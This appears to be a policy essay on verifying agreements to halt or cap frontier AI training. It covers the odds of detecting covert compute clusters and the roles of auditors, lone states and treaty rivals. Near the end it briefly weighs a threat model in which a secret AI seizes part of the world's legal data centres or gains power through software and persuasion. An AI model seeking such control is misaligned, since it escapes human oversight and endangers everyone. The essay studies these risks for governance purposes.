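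MIRI wants to raise L. It expects leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone to threaten almost anything to stop it, starting with sanctions and going as far as destroying a cheat's AI infrastructure. They would also see a smaller G, since a successful covert project would endanger their own country. One commentator on Plan A therefore thinks that neither the United States nor China would attempt a covert project in a world frightened enough to sign such a deal. The same commentator puts the chance that spies would uncover one at over 70%, but only in a world that had also dismantled the chip supply chain.

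Another commentator answers that each country could still gain an advantage by going slightly further than the other. If both feared AI more, they would agree on a lower ceiling and cheat on that one. This is the better argument in general, because governments rarely consider a technology so dangerous that a small lead is worthless. But it shows only that countries would be tempted to cheat. The strength of the temptation would depend on how far beyond the ceiling they went, and a small step might not be worth the risk of an attack.

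### Finding a project in time

A detection probability means little without a period attached to it. A search that would find 90% of covert projects within five years may find almost none within a month, and a discovery prevents harm only if

time to find + time to confirm + time to respond < time until the project succeeds

The next table assumes that a verifier has a 50% chance of finding a given covert project in any year it operates, spread evenly over the year. Every run uses 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The last column allows 60 days to confirm the discovery and stop the run.

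| Covert project | Time it must stay hidden | Chance of finding it before it finishes | Chance of finding it at least 60 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, existing machines | 29 days | 5% | None |
| 30,000 H100-equivalents, existing machines | 96 days | 17% | 7% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, existing machines | 289 days | 42% | 35% |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, after 18 months of building | 2.3 years | 80% | 77% |

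The table understates the verifier's chance of finding the larger cluster, because 100,000 chips in one place are easier to find than 10,000. But the larger cluster finishes ten times sooner, so it would have to be ten times as easy to find on any given day for the overall risk of detection to be the same. That is plausible if the project builds a new 100-megawatt site, but doubtful if it takes over machines that were already running.

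The last row shows how much a verifier gains from construction time, and an agreement could preserve that advantage. If parties must declare large data centres when they break ground, rather than when they switch them on, an undeclared building site is already a violation, and the verifier can act before training starts. For machines that already exist, a register that reveals missing chips within days gives similar early warning, since a project has to move or relabel its chips before it can use them.

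The time a covert project would need to succeed is usually the least certain quantity. During a long halt, governments would no longer know what a few thousand chips could achieve. As a possible remedy, MIRI discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert one might have, to show how far the covert project could have got. MIRI is torn about the idea because the shadow project would itself be doing the dangerous research. Its results would also be misleading if the covert project had twice as many chips or better researchers.

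### One developer, one state, two rivals

What a verifier can achieve depends on who is promising restraint and what rights the promise gives to outsiders.

| Who is restrained | Main measures | Largest gap | Would detection come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single developer | Contracts, usage logs from suppliers, payment records, whistleblowers | Compute that an investor, affiliate or government supplies without a contract | Often, if suppliers report daily; rarely, if auditors wait for invoices |
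| A single state acting alone | Satellites, espionage, trade data, defectors | Secret state sites that nobody has a right to inspect | Sometimes for new construction; seldom for existing machines |
| Two rivals under an agreement | All of these, plus a chip register, inspections and protected interviews | Chips that one side hid before the agreement began | Probably for large new sites; uncertain for chips already hidden |

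For a single developer, access to records is a bigger obstacle than detection. If the few suppliers of a company like OpenAI sent an auditor daily totals for every account linked to the company, the auditor could detect a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents within about two days, when it would be 7% complete. The supplier could then respond quickly by closing the account. With this access, a 90% chance of detecting rented clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents seems attainable, though nobody has tried this arrangement.

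The same audit done from monthly invoices would be nearly useless during a pause as short as OpenAI's 11 days in September. It could still establish afterwards whether the company had kept its word, which has some value if there is another pause. A developer's own government could strengthen the audit with a law compelling suppliers and investors to answer the auditor's questions. Without such a law, the auditor relies on companies with a commercial interest in keeping the developer happy.

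A state that announces a halt on its own gives outsiders much less evidence. It can inspect its own companies and publish the results, but a rival has no reason to believe them and must rely on satellites, spies and whatever trade records exist abroad. How well the rival can estimate the maximum size of a hidden project from these sources varies enormously from state to state. Exporters' records give a usable upper limit for a country that imports all its advanced chips, but almost none for the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute. China is in between, since it imports some chips and makes others.

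Access is an even larger problem than counting. A foreign intelligence agency might notice a suspicious building early, as agencies did with some nuclear plants, but have no legal way to look inside. It could publish what it knew, at some risk to its sources, or keep watching. Its government would probably treat a unilateral halt as a statement of intent and go on preparing for the worst. The halting state could improve its credibility by inviting foreign inspectors without a treaty, but it would reveal the locations of its clusters and get nothing in return.

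Two rivals under an agreement can do far more, because each gives up some secrecy to learn about the other. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and Plan A both assume such an agreement. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing, and inspections would let either side settle a suspicion within days or weeks instead of years. The two estimates of what would still escape are similar. MIRI's 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05% to 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, compared with 0.1% to 1.4% for Plan A. This similarity is weak evidence, since both figures are judgements by advocates of such a deal and neither is based on a past case.

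Such an agreement would be weakest in its first year or two. Governments would still be compiling the register and moving chips, and the monitoring equipment might not be ready. Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown for roughly this reason. But a shutdown also stops the legal projects that are supposed to stay ahead of any covert project.

The same hidden cluster would pose different risks under the two versions of the agreement. Kokotajlo's group argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone else's AI keeps improving, but might give a great deal under a full halt, where a covert project could work for ten years on better algorithms and then pull ahead. A critic who prefers to dismantle the chip industry argues that a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it might only need to take over a few per cent of the existing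 legal clusters. In a world without large data centres, robots or automated factories, the critic says, even a very capable secret AI would need years of visible building to turn its abilities into power. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on whether a secret AI could do great harm with software and persuasion alone.

Rivals who watch each other may also neglect third parties. One commenter asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up chips that no longer had a legal use. MIRI replied that most chips would still have a legal market, for running existing models, and that few people have the necessary skills, but it agreed that the problem was not trivial. A cartel is unlikely to attempt frontier training, but a wealthy state outside the agreement might, and the parties could not demand an inspection there.
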